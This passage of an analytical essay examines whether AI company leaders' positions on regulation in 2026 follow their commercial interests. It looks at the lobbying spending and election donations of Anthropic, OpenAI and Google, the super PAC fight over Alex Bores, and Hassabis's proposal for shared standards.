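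In 2026 Altman returned to supporting regulation when OpenAI's lead had shrunk even further, which is the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. Axios reports that he wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries, using access to models and markets as leverage. By then the US government had restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any settled procedure. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway has good reason to want clear rules. Altman's positions have followed the political mood in Washington more closely than OpenAI's place in the market, though growing evidence of danger could also explain the latest change.

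### Who paid for which politics

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more on lobbying as Congress has paid more attention to AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million, which was normal for it.

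Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. These match Amodei's public priorities, so the company's lobbying seems consistent with his warnings. But federal disclosures don't show how much a company spent on each subject or what it asked for in a meeting.

Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman and his wife were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes that group's aim as blocking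 state rules and punishing the politicians who push them.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers. He ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

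Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's $40 million in donations supporting regulation contradicts this. The donations are strong evidence that Anthropic wants the rules it asks for in public, but they don't show why. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, gave a cynical explanation: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

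Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with what he has written. In November 2026 he and Altman proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. He had already helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote one of the few American laws on the subject. Leading the Future campaigns for light rules, so wanting strict national rules instead of state ones would not explain his donations. The network had just over $20 million left after the election, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. If Brockman means what he wrote, the next donations should go to candidates who would make the proposal law.

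### Google can profit from its rivals

Google has less to lose from cooperation than Anthropic or OpenAI do. It owns part of Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models and supplies it with computing. The Information reports that OpenAI has also arranged to rent chips from Google Cloud. If every laboratory slowed down by the same amount, Google would still have its advertising business and would still earn money from its competitors.

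Hassabis's call for shared standards therefore puts little burden on his employer. The body he proposes would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Of the three leaders' plans, this is the easiest for a company with a large legal department to comply with. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it, and Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios. Such wide approval might mean that the plan is sound, but it might also mean that no large company expects the plan to harm its business.

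Even so, commercial interests don't explain much of what Hassabis has said. He would have preferred to build AGI slowly in a scientific institution, which would have given Google no product to sell. Legg's fears also predate Google's purchase of DeepMind. And Hassabis would have had little commercial reason to call for a slower pace while OpenAI had more users than Google.

Google's business better explains why Hassabis says so little about particular governments. The company sells cloud services in many countries, including to governments, and has agreed to develop an AI centre with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Business ties don't force a leader to be quiet, since Anthropic also takes Gulf money and Amodei writes about dictators at length. But they matter more for a leader like Hassabis, who doesn't run the parent company.

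Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has sounded quite different from Hassabis. Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) quotes him as saying at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". It also quotes Legg as saying that AI "can and should be regulated". Pichai answers to Alphabet's shareholders, and his ranking of the dangers is what one would expect from commercial interest. If Hassabis and Legg were simply following Google's interests, they would probably sound more like him.

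Google's lobbying doesn't show which of them the company listens to. Raw Story reports that Alphabet spent $16.62 million on lobbying in 2025, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, but the total includes lobbying on other issues. Hassabis published his framework in July 2026. If Google's lobbyists asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory, that would be a good sign that the company supports the framework, because a proposal that is now merely popular could then delay a Gemini release.
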